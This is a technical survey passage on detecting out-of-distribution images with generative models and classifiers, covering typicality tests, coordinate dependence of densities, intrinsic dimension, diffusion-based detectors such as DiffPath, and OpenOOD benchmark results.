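| Model | Batches from | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Glow, trained on CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, trained on SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
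| Glow, trained on ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, trained on FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, trained on FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

With ten images at a time, the test detects every batch of house numbers, which a plain likelihood threshold would have accepted. With two images at a time, it misses more than half of the batches. Averaging over M images shrinks the random variation by a factor of √M but doesn't change the difference between the two sources, so large batches are much easier to judge. A classifier usually has to judge one input at a time, and for a single image the test amounts to a likelihood threshold with both an upper and a lower limit.

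Larger batches don't help when two collections have nearly the same likelihoods. This happened with the letters in the last row, and also with a Glow trained on celebrity portraits and tested on CIFAR-10. When a model trained on CIFAR-10 was given CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar data, the test flagged only about 20% of batches, even at M = 150.

Two other results suggest that these models' own samples differ from real images. With a flow, the test can also check whether an image's noise value lies in the right shell. This version flagged only 35% of SVHN batches at M = 25 and no batches of MNIST digits. Estimating H from images the model generated, instead of from training images, also made the test worse. For a Glow trained on ImageNet, detection of SVHN pairs fell from 78% to 29%.

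### How much do the densities of photographs vary?

Samples from a normal distribution in many dimensions all have nearly the same log density, so the typical set covers only a narrow range of log densities. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) found no such narrow range for photographs.

One way to estimate the density of images is to train a network to output an image's log density directly, at any level of added noise. Training matches both how the log density changes with the image and how it changes with the noise level. The network learns the first by removing noise, as in a diffusion model. The second keeps the values consistent across noise levels. With enough noise added, an image's density is close to that of a known normal distribution, which fixes the values at all other noise levels.

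Among 50,000 greyscale ImageNet pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, the highest density was about 10^14,000 times the lowest. For the same number of samples from a 4,096-dimensional standard normal distribution, the ratio would be less than 10^200. Pictures of small objects on blank backgrounds had the highest densities, and pictures full of dense texture had the lowest. Since both kinds appear in the dataset, the textured pictures must occupy a far larger volume of image space, which makes up for their low density.

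This weakens the case for judging single images by typicality. A narrow band of log densities would exclude many ordinary photographs, while a band wide enough to include both a bird against a white sky and a field of gravel would also admit any unfamiliar image whose density falls between theirs. The average log density of a batch varies less, so the test of Nalisnick and colleagues can still work on groups of images.

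These densities are estimates, but they do not depend much on which pictures the network was trained on. When Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 pictures, the networks gave each picture almost the same log density. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks could still share a bias.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even the true density would not settle which inputs are unusual. Any input can be written in different coordinates without losing information. If z = f(x) and f is invertible, the density in the new coordinates is

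p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, called the Jacobian, and its determinant measures how much f stretches volume there. Stretching spreads the same probability over more space and lowers the density.

In one dimension, the determinant is just the slope of f. Suppose f is the cumulative distribution function F, which turns each measurement into the share of the data below it. The slope of F is the density itself, so

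p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / p_X(x) = 1

If we replace each animal's size with the fraction of animals smaller than it, an animal of median size becomes 0.5 and one larger than 99.99% of the others becomes 0.9999. Both points have a density of exactly 1, so a likelihood threshold can't distinguish them. Neither can the typicality test, because −log p is 0 at every point and the entropy is also 0. The same method works in any number of dimensions if we transform the values in order, each according to its distribution given the earlier ones.

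Other transformations can produce almost any ranking. Requiring the new coordinates to follow a particular distribution, such as the standard normal, doesn't prevent this. Le Lan and Dinh proved that, in two or more dimensions, a transformation can exchange the densities of any two points and leave the distribution as a whole unchanged. Therefore, even a flow that maps images to perfectly normal noise doesn't determine which images are unusual.

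Ordinary image processing also changes densities. Suppose a camera stores the square root of each brightness value b, on a scale from 0 to 1. The slope is 1/(2√b), so each value multiplies the density by 2√b. This factor is 0.4 at a brightness of 0.04 and 1.6 at 0.64. A picture with a uniform brightness of 0.64 therefore gains a factor of 4 per value over one at 0.04, or 2 bits per dimension. That is almost twice the 1.07 bits per dimension by which Glow's log-likelihoods for house numbers exceeded those for CIFAR-10 photographs.

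Le Lan and Dinh also give an example in plain pixel values. Almost all the pixels are close to black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. (The paper gives a much smaller share for white, but its densities are correct only with 1/1,001.) The near-black pixels are spread over a thousand times more colour space than the white ones, so both have the same density, and only the dark grey pixels have a lower one. A density threshold and a typicality test would therefore both flag the grey pixels and accept the white ones, although most people would pick out the white ones as unusual.

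The formula applies to continuous data. Relabelling discrete values, such as whole-number pixels or text tokens, doesn't change their probabilities. But those probabilities still depend on how people round brightness or divide text into tokens, and they seldom choose a method with unusual inputs in mind.

### Comparing labels does not have this problem

The same formula shows that a generative classifier's choice of label is safe from this objection. The amount of stretching at x depends on x and f, but not on the label. For two labels y₁ and y₂,

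p_Z(z|y₁) / p_Z(z|y₂) = [p_X(x|y₁) / |det J(x)|] / [p_X(x|y₂) / |det J(x)|] = p_X(x|y₁) / p_X(x|y₂)

The Jacobian factor cancels in the posterior, so the predicted label stays the same. But f can change how the densities of two different inputs compare, because it may stretch space differently at each.

In the earlier example, cats and dogs have normal distributions with means of −1 and +1. If we record e^x instead of x, the slope of this transformation is e^x, so every log density falls by x.

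| x | Dog, before | Cat, before | Overall, before | Dog, after | Cat, after | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.92 | −8.92 | −3.61 | −5.92 | −11.92 | −6.61 |
| −5 | −18.92 | −8.92 | −9.61 | −13.92 | −3.92 | −4.61 |

The animal at −5 looks more unusual than the one at 3 before the change and less unusual afterward. But "dog" still leads by 6 for the first animal, and "cat" still leads by 10 for the second.

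This derivation assumes that we rewrite the same model in new coordinates. A new model trained on the transformed data might learn something different, and a diffusion classifier that adds noise in the new coordinates would get different denoising errors. The result also doesn't mean that the label is right, because any error in p(x|cat) carries over to the new coordinates.

The factor introduced by changing coordinates also cancels in the ratio of two models' densities for the same input, which Le Lan and Dinh consider an advantage of using likelihood ratios to detect unfamiliar inputs. But the ratio requires a second distribution, and choosing one means guessing what unfamiliar inputs look like. Using a density threshold alone also involves such a guess, because it is equivalent to using a ratio whose second density is uniform in the chosen coordinates.

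### Is the model to blame?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a perfect density model would detect unfamiliar inputs. Nobody would expect the distribution behind CIFAR-10 to ever produce a house number. If so, the true density of a house number is zero. Changing coordinates divides the density by a Jacobian factor, which leaves zero unchanged, so a perfect model would detect every house number in any coordinates. On this view, real models fail because they estimate the density badly.

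A small error in a density model can make unfamiliar images more probable than familiar ones. Suppose the training distribution contains a million images, all equally probable, and there are 100 unfamiliar ones. A model that wrongly moves 0.01% of the probability to the unfamiliar images gives each of them a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each familiar image now has. Only one in 10,000 of the model's samples would be an unfamiliar image, and the average negative log-likelihood of familiar images would rise from 13.8155 to 13.8156. This could happen with house numbers if there are far fewer possible smooth images than textured ones, which seems plausible.

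Test scores would hardly reveal such an error. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019), which had already attributed detection failures to badly fitting models, points out that nobody knows the true entropy of a collection of photographs. A good likelihood on test images therefore can't show how close the model is to perfect.

Zhang and colleagues also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, typical sequences of 100 tosses have about 75 heads. The typical set therefore excludes 100 heads in a row, although this is the single most probable sequence. One could replace a sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails in the set with the all-heads sequence. The new set would be the same size and slightly more probable, but a test based on it would classify the removed sequence as unfamiliar.

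In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) take the success of their typicality-based test as a sign that a model can be sound even when its likelihoods fail to detect outliers. Zhang and colleagues reply that such tests may simply compensate for the model's errors. If a model wrongly gives images of house numbers very high likelihoods, a detector that rejects very high likelihoods will catch them, whatever caused the mistake.

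The main dispute is whether the two distributions overlap. Le Lan and Dinh point out that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the photographs would make every density positive, but the densities could still be tiny. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a house number differs from the closest possible CIFAR-10 photograph by 0.1 in each of its 3,072 values. That distance would lower the house number's log-density by 3,072 × 10²/2, or about 154,000, nats. Glow gives house numbers a log-likelihood only about 2,300 nats higher than it gives photographs, and the square-root example changed the comparison by about 4,300. A perfect model would therefore very probably detect house numbers in any ordinary coordinates.

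The case is weaker for unfamiliar inputs that the training distribution occasionally produces, or comes close to producing. Their density isn't zero, so their ranking depends on the coordinates. Zhang and colleagues also proved that no test on single inputs, even one that uses the true density, can beat guessing against every source of unfamiliar data. For example, moving each sample from a two-dimensional normal distribution onto a diagonal line, while keeping its distance from the origin, produces an obviously different distribution but leaves the samples' densities under the original one unchanged.

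### High density in thin regions

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, agree that CIFAR-10 and SVHN probably don't overlap, but they explain how a model can assign house numbers a high density and still never generate one. Their explanation uses local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which an image can change without its density falling sharply.

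Suppose a model in three dimensions has two separate clusters. The familiar one is a flat disc, with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third. The unfamiliar one is a needle, with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. If the needle gets 0.1% of the probability, the density at its centre is still about ten times the density at the centre of the disc, because the needle's volume is so much smaller. With thousands of dimensions, the difference in volume can be far larger. Simple images resemble the needle because there are fewer ways to change them and still have an image of the same kind.

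For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the dimension by counting the directions around the input in which the flow doesn't shrink its noise to almost nothing. For a diffusion model, they add slight noise to the image many times and record the direction in which the model would correct each noisy copy. These corrections point back toward plausible images, so they estimate the dimension by subtracting the number of independent corrections from the total number of independent directions.

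Their detector accepts an input only if its likelihood and dimension each exceed a threshold. The table gives AUROC for the likelihood alone and for the two thresholds together.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
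| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity portraits | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |

Unlike the corrections for complexity and background, the second threshold doesn't worsen detection where the likelihood already worked. But these figures are somewhat inflated. An ordinary AUROC varies one threshold, while this one uses the best pair of thresholds for each rate of false alarms, and finding that pair requires labelled unfamiliar images. Either threshold can be set so low that it has no effect, so the combined score can hardly be worse than the better of the two individual scores. For the flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, dimension alone scores 0.936. With the datasets swapped, it scores 0.014, and all of the success comes from the likelihood.

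Kamkari and colleagues also in effect tested a perfect density model directly, by replacing the real familiar images with images the model had generated. Every model is a perfect density model of its own samples, so a bad fit to CIFAR-10 can't affect this comparison. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 still gave images of house numbers higher likelihoods than its own samples, with an AUROC of 0.014. Adding the second threshold raised the AUROC to 0.950.

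They take this as evidence that a poor fit is not the explanation. The result shows that knowing a density exactly is not enough to detect unfamiliar inputs when that density is positive on them, but it doesn't establish that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs gives house numbers a positive density, which Zhang and colleagues deny. Some of the same results point to a bad fit. A flow trained on MNIST separated real digits from clothes perfectly by likelihood, with an AUROC of 1.000, but scored 0.007 when its own generated digits replaced the real ones. If the model had matched the data, real and generated digits would have had similar likelihoods.

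The outcome also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues treated a Glow flow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and used its exact density to distinguish its samples from celebrity portraits. The AUROC was 0.96, while a different flow used by Kamkari and colleagues scored 0.239 on a similar task. A second Glow, trained briefly on samples from the first, fitted those samples worse but detected the portraits slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98.

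There is independent support for the link between density and dimension. Guth and colleagues measured a similar quantity from the error that remains after removing noise:

effective dimension = (average squared error in the restored image) / (variance of the noise)

A denoiser can remove noise that makes a picture implausible, but not noise that turns it into another plausible picture, so the remaining error reflects the number of directions in which the picture can change and stay plausible. Across a wide range of noise levels, photographs with high density had far fewer such directions than those with low density. But all of these were familiar ImageNet pictures, so a detector that rejects inputs with few such directions may also reject an ordinary photograph of a small object on a white background.

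## Do likelihoods detect unfamiliar inputs better than a classifier's confidence does?

A discriminative classifier can flag unfamiliar inputs too, even though it has no model of p(x). Its network turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer turns those features into a score, called a logit, for each label. Researchers have built detectors from both features and logits.

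### Confidence, energy and distance

The simplest detector flags an input when the maximum softmax probability, which is the posterior of the label the classifier picks, is low. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it as a baseline in 2016, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still counts it among the most competitive methods.

A second detector uses the energy,

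E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x))

where f_k(x) is the logit for label k and the sum runs over all the labels. It flags inputs with high energy. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the posterior unchanged but shifts the energy, as Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues point out in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019). The energy therefore carries information that the posterior lacks, but ordinary training doesn't determine what that information is. In the earlier example, where cats and dogs have means of −1 and +1, one classifier might use the logits x for dog and −x for cat. Another might use the log of each class's density times its prior. Both give exactly the right posterior.

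| x | Posterior for dog | Energy, logits x and −x | Energy, logits from the densities | Squared distance to the nearest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | −1.13 | 1.49 | 0 |
| 10 | almost 1 | −10.00 | 42.11 | 81 |

The strange animal at x = 10 is more familiar than an average dog according to the first classifier's energy, but extremely unfamiliar according to the second's. Training on labels alone gives no reason to prefer the second classifier.

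The last column shows the third detector, the Mahalanobis distance, with x as the only feature. For a real network, h is the vector of features, μ_c is the average vector for class c, and Σ is the covariance within classes:

D² = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Dividing by the covariance makes a given difference count for more in directions where familiar images hardly vary. If the features of each class follow a bell curve with a shared covariance, as in linear discriminant analysis, the highest class log density is a constant minus D²/2, so the detector is equivalent to a likelihood. The main difference from the likelihoods in the last two sections is that it models features from a discriminative network instead of pixels.

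### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures whether an input is unfamiliar. They trained a ResNet-18 on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It reached 95% accuracy, but it never had to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

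To see how far this problem extends, they took networks trained on ImageNet and gave them three kinds of unfamiliar image: surface textures, plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection, and objects from ImageNet-OOD, whose classes are outside the usual 1,000. For each combination of network and image type, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar and unfamiliar images. They called it an oracle because it learns from examples of the images it has to detect, which a real detector doesn't have. The oracle still made mistakes, even with the largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on a huge collection of images. Its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

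Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, because a curved boundary might separate features that a straight one can't. But real detectors did worse than the oracle. When Li and colleagues used unfamiliar examples to choose how many of the main directions of variation to keep, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by over 10 percentage points on average. However, the best choice for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist images worse. The features often contain the necessary information, but which of them matter depends on the type of unfamiliar input, which isn't known in advance.

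Another problem with confidence is that a classifier can be unsure of the label even when the input is familiar. An ordinary photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it may fit several ImageNet labels, so a good classifier should be unsure. When Li and colleagues tested whether confidence-based detectors could tell such photographs from ImageNet-OOD images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A classifier can also be sure of a label that doesn't apply. All the confidence-based detectors they tried performed near chance on striped textures.

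They also set the threshold on the maximum softmax probability so that it accepted 95% of familiar images. This threshold accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar images across 14 networks and the three unfamiliar collections. The largest DINOv2 model accepted between 45% and 56%.

Their test on language is less convincing. They took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on new sentence pairs based on image captions. The detectors missed about 95% of these pairs. But the new pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so the model's confident answers may well have been right.

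### Can extra training fix it?

One remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to give every label the same probability on unrelated images. In tests by Li and colleagues, this improved detection on most datasets but not on MNIST digits, which looked nothing like the outliers used in training. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on new or damaged images of the familiar classes, since a network trained to give uncertain predictions on unusual images will also do so when those images show a familiar class.

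Another remedy is to add a label for "anything else". One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Averaging over many plausible networks and treating their disagreement as a warning has a different flaw. The disagreement shrinks as the training data grows, even if the new data contains nothing like the unfamiliar input. For example, a training set of airplanes, cats and trucks contains no dogs, whether it has a thousand examples or a million.

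### Why a better density model can be a worse detector

A generative model seems to avoid these problems because it models the inputs themselves. Li and colleagues reply that p(x) doesn't answer the question either. By Bayes' rule, deciding whether x is unfamiliar requires the ratio

p(x|unfamiliar) / p(x)

and even a perfect density model supplies only the bottom half.

In their example, familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar data follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The density model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and an adjustable mean. The table gives the AUROC for several choices of that mean, and the last column gives the AUROC when the unfamiliar data are centred at −2 instead.

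| Mean of the model | Divergence from the familiar data (nats) | AUROC, unfamiliar data at +2 | AUROC, unfamiliar data at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| −5 | 12.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

A model with its mean at −5 fits the familiar data very poorly but detects unfamiliar data at +2 better than the perfect model does. Some of the perfect model's false alarms are familiar points far to the left, where there is hardly any unfamiliar data to detect. The bad model never flags those points because it assigns higher likelihoods to points on the left.

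The last column shows the limits of this argument. The bad model does well only because its error happens to point away from the unfamiliar data. If those data lie on the other side, it does far worse than guessing, while the perfect model scores 0.86 either way. So a well-fitted model is not the best detector for any one kind of unfamiliar data, but it is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which kind to expect.

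Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real networks. They fitted the model behind the Mahalanobis distance, a mixture of bell curves with one per class, to the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, the model fit familiar images steadily worse but detected ImageNet-OOD steadily better. One plausible reason is that the measured covariance puts great weight on directions in which familiar images hardly vary, and new objects may not differ in those directions. Among normalizing flows trained on celebrity portraits, the worst-fitting models detected CIFAR-10 images poorly, but beyond a certain point, better likelihoods also went with worse detection.

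They also tested DiT, the diffusion model behind several of the classifiers described earlier, using its denoising error as the score. It did fairly well on iNaturalist images but failed badly on textures. When they added noise to texture images, DiT could often remove it accurately, even though it had never trained on those images. A model that can do this gives textures a low error whether or not it trained on them.

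Part of the difficulty is that what counts as "unfamiliar" depends on the purpose. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cats and dogs, but ten breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog. An accurate model gives each dog breed a probability 100 times lower than each cat breed. That difference doesn't help someone who wants to detect things that are neither cats nor dogs, such as cars.

### Density and confidence from the same network

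Comparing a flow with a classifier means comparing two different networks. Joint energy-based models, which Chang Ortega and colleagues used to study shape bias, allow a fairer test because the same logits provide both the posterior and the density. The density is proportional to exp(−E(x)), and the unknown constant doesn't affect how images are ranked. Grathwohl and colleagues trained such a model on CIFAR-10 to predict labels, raise the density of real images and lower the density of images it generated. This training ties the energy to density, which ordinary classifier training doesn't do. The table shows AUROC.

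| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Joint model, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Joint model, confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Joint model, slope of the density | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, confidence | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The joint model's density detected unfamiliar images much better than Glow's did, but the joint model's confidence did better still on all three collections. This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that a density detects unfamiliar images better than a classifier's confidence does. However, the density was trained only approximately, and training regularly broke down and had to be restarted. On portraits, the generative training evidently helped, since both of the joint model's scores beat the ordinary classifier's.

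The fourth row uses the length of the gradient of log p(x), which measures how steeply the density changes around an image. Grathwohl and colleagues reasoned that an image with a high density but almost no probability around it must sit on a narrow spike. This doesn't always hold. For a standard normal distribution, the gradient at x has length ‖x‖, so the score ranks images exactly as the density does and treats the origin as the most familiar point. For Glow, the score worked on SVHN (0.95) but did worse than guessing on CIFAR-100 (0.46) and portraits (0.29).

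### Using more of a diffusion model

A single likelihood compresses everything the model computes into one number. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, kept more of it. Their detector works as follows:

1. Add noise to the image at each of 100 levels, from slight to overwhelming.
2. Have the diffusion model restore a clean image from each noisy copy.
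3. Compare each restored image with the original in two ways, by pixel error and by the distance between their features in AlexNet, an image classifier.
4. Express each of the 200 results relative to its usual range for familiar images, and average them.

The model can restore almost any image that has a little noise added, but when there is a lot of noise, it draws a new image of the kind it trained on. At noise levels in between, it restores familiar images well and turns unfamiliar ones into something else. Using all the levels avoids having to guess which ones are useful.

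For a model trained on CIFAR-10, this method detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.061 for the likelihood of a Glow model. But the pixel error alone scored 0.402, and the AlexNet features alone scored 0.985. The method worked on this pair because a discriminative network measured how similar the images restored by the diffusion model were to the originals. The detector also needs 5,050 runs of the diffusion network per image. Reducing the number of noise levels to 25 cut this to 1,225 and lowered the average AUROC by less than 0.01.

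Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, looked instead at the smooth path from an image to pure noise. The network's noise prediction gives the path's direction and speed, and the change in that prediction shows how the path bends. Their method, DiffPath, follows the path in ten steps and summarises it in six numbers: the sums of the first, second and third powers of the predictions and of their changes. It fits a simple density to these numbers for familiar images and flags new images whose numbers fall where the density is low.

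The diffusion model doesn't need to be trained on the familiar images. One model, trained on celebrity portraits, was used for every test in the next table. The likelihoods and restorations came from models trained on each familiar collection. The last column is an average over twelve pairs of collections.

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | Portraits vs SVHN | Average |
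|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood (ELBO) | 0.091 | 0.521 | 0.990 | 0.105 | 0.689 |
| Restoration, repeated by Heng and colleagues | 0.390 | 0.536 | 0.951 | 0.636 | 0.746 |
| DiffPath | 0.910 | 0.590 | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.931 |

The figure in the second row differs sharply from the 0.979 that Graham and colleagues reported. Heng and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their figure is close to the original method's score with pixel error alone, so their version may have relied less on the AlexNet features.

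They also found that resizing images can easily distort such a test. CIFAR-10 images are small and portraits are large, so resizing both to the model's 64 × 64 pixel input blurs only the CIFAR-10 images. With a model trained on ImageNet, DiffPath separated CIFAR-10 from portraits with an AUROC of 0.999. When they shrank the portraits first, so that both collections were equally blurred, the AUROC fell to 0.502, which showed that DiffPath had been detecting blur.

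*Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) retrained DiffPath on scientific data and got AUROCs of 0.863 to 0.993. It also warns that ordinary flow-matching models, a newer relative of diffusion models, send unfamiliar inputs along straight paths that look just like those of valid data, so DiffPath may not work with them. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* uses a method closer to the likelihood itself, correcting for complexity with the share of the ELBO that comes from low noise levels.

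### Side by side on a common benchmark

Most of these tests use pairs of collections that look nothing alike, such as photographs and house numbers. OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, separates these easy cases from "near" ones, in which the unfamiliar images show similar kinds of object to the familiar ones. Its larger second version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), reports results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, none of which is best on every dataset. It also tests whether detectors can reject new classes while accepting altered images of familiar ones, such as a blurry photo of a dog, and all current approaches did much worse on this test.

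Heng and colleagues compared DiffPath with four detectors built on discriminative classifiers, using two of the near tests. KNN measures an input's distance to the most similar training images in feature space, and ViM combines features with logits. KLM and DICE mainly use the classifier's outputs.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-200, near |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.907 | 0.816 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.787 |
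| KLM | 0.792 | 0.808 |
| DICE | 0.783 | 0.818 |
| DiffPath | 0.607 | 0.845 |

(The paper labels the second dataset Tiny ImageNet, but the unfamiliar images are the ones that OpenOOD pairs with ImageNet-200, a subset with 200 classes.)

On CIFAR-10, every discriminative detector beat DiffPath by a wide margin. The diffusion model's training on ImageNet isn't the main reason, because training it on CIFAR-10 raised its score against CIFAR-100 only from 0.580 to 0.604. Heng and colleagues suggest that learning to classify forces a network to pick up fine differences between objects, which a model of whole images can neglect. This explanation is consistent with the failure of the other network to detect dogs, because that network had only three classes to tell apart. A network that separates ten classes, including cats, dogs, deer and horses, needs features that also help with animals it hasn't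 seen.

The generative method scores higher on ImageNet-200, though by less than 0.03. DiffPath also needs no labels, whereas the other four methods depend on a classifier trained with labels. Neither column shows results for plain likelihood, which scored only 0.521 for a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

### Where plain likelihood works

Plain likelihood works very well when the familiar images are simpler than the unfamiliar ones. A Glow model trained on SVHN house numbers detects CIFAR-10 photographs almost perfectly. But in Graham and colleagues' tests, it scored only 0.502 on house numbers turned upside down, which have the same colours and smoothness as the originals. The model had apparently detected the CIFAR-10 photographs by their greater complexity, not by their lack of digits.

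Results on medical scans were mostly good. Graham and colleagues trained a model on each of six kinds of scan and tested it on the other five. At 64 × 64 pixels, likelihood scored between 0.929 and 0.987 for CT scans of the abdomen, chest and head and MRI scans of the breast. It scored only 0.736 for hand X-rays and 0.549 for chest X-rays, though the chest X-ray score rose to 0.901 at twice the resolution. The restoration method never scored below 0.993.

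Tables of data, such as census records, are another favourable case because unfamiliar rows rarely get higher likelihoods than familiar ones. This is probably because each column means something by itself. The number of values in each input also matters. In the earlier example of a normal distribution, halving the standard deviation of the new data raised their average log density by 0.375 nats per dimension. Over 3,072 dimensions, the total increase is 29 times the natural spread of log densities among familiar inputs. Over ten dimensions, it is only 1.7 times the spread, so a difference in content has a better chance of outweighing the increase.

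But avoiding that reversal doesn't guarantee good detection. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested likelihoods on five tables, treating one class of rows as familiar and each of the others as unfamiliar. The models were probabilistic circuits, which build a distribution over all the columns by multiplying and averaging simpler distributions over some of them. Each node of the circuit is a distribution, so one pass gives a likelihood for every node as well as for the whole row.

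The paper's method uses these extra likelihoods. It averages each node's likelihood over a batch of rows and measures the distance between these averages and those expected for familiar data. Both the expected averages and the random variation needed to set an approximate threshold can be calculated exactly from the circuit, so the test needs no held-out data. The table compares this method with the likelihood of the whole row and with a typicality test, each set to give about 5% false alarms on data drawn from the circuit.

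| Rows per batch | Detected, likelihood | Detected, typicality | Detected, node likelihoods | False alarms on real data, likelihood | False alarms on real data, node likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| 10 | 28% | 35% | 72% | 5% | 7% |
| 100 | 54% | 61% | 99% | 7% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 85% | 100% | 45% | 18% |

On single rows, likelihood flagged 9% of the unfamiliar ones and 5% of the familiar ones, so it barely distinguished them. This test is harder than telling a photograph from a house number because two classes from the same table can be very similar. The node likelihoods were no better on single rows but improved much faster with larger batches.

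Two results make this advantage less impressive. A general method for comparing samples, which uses no likelihoods, detected 68% of the batches of ten, almost as many as the new method's 72%. In another experiment in the same paper, what seems to be the same version of the new method detected 37% of batches of ten and 92% of batches of 100.

The false alarms occur because the circuit doesn't fit the real data exactly. An error too small to notice in one row becomes clear when a test averages over 1,000 rows. The error matters more for images, which are harder to model. On MNIST digits, the new method wrongly flagged 18% of familiar batches of 1,000 images when the images were reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, and 82% at the full 28 × 28 pixels.
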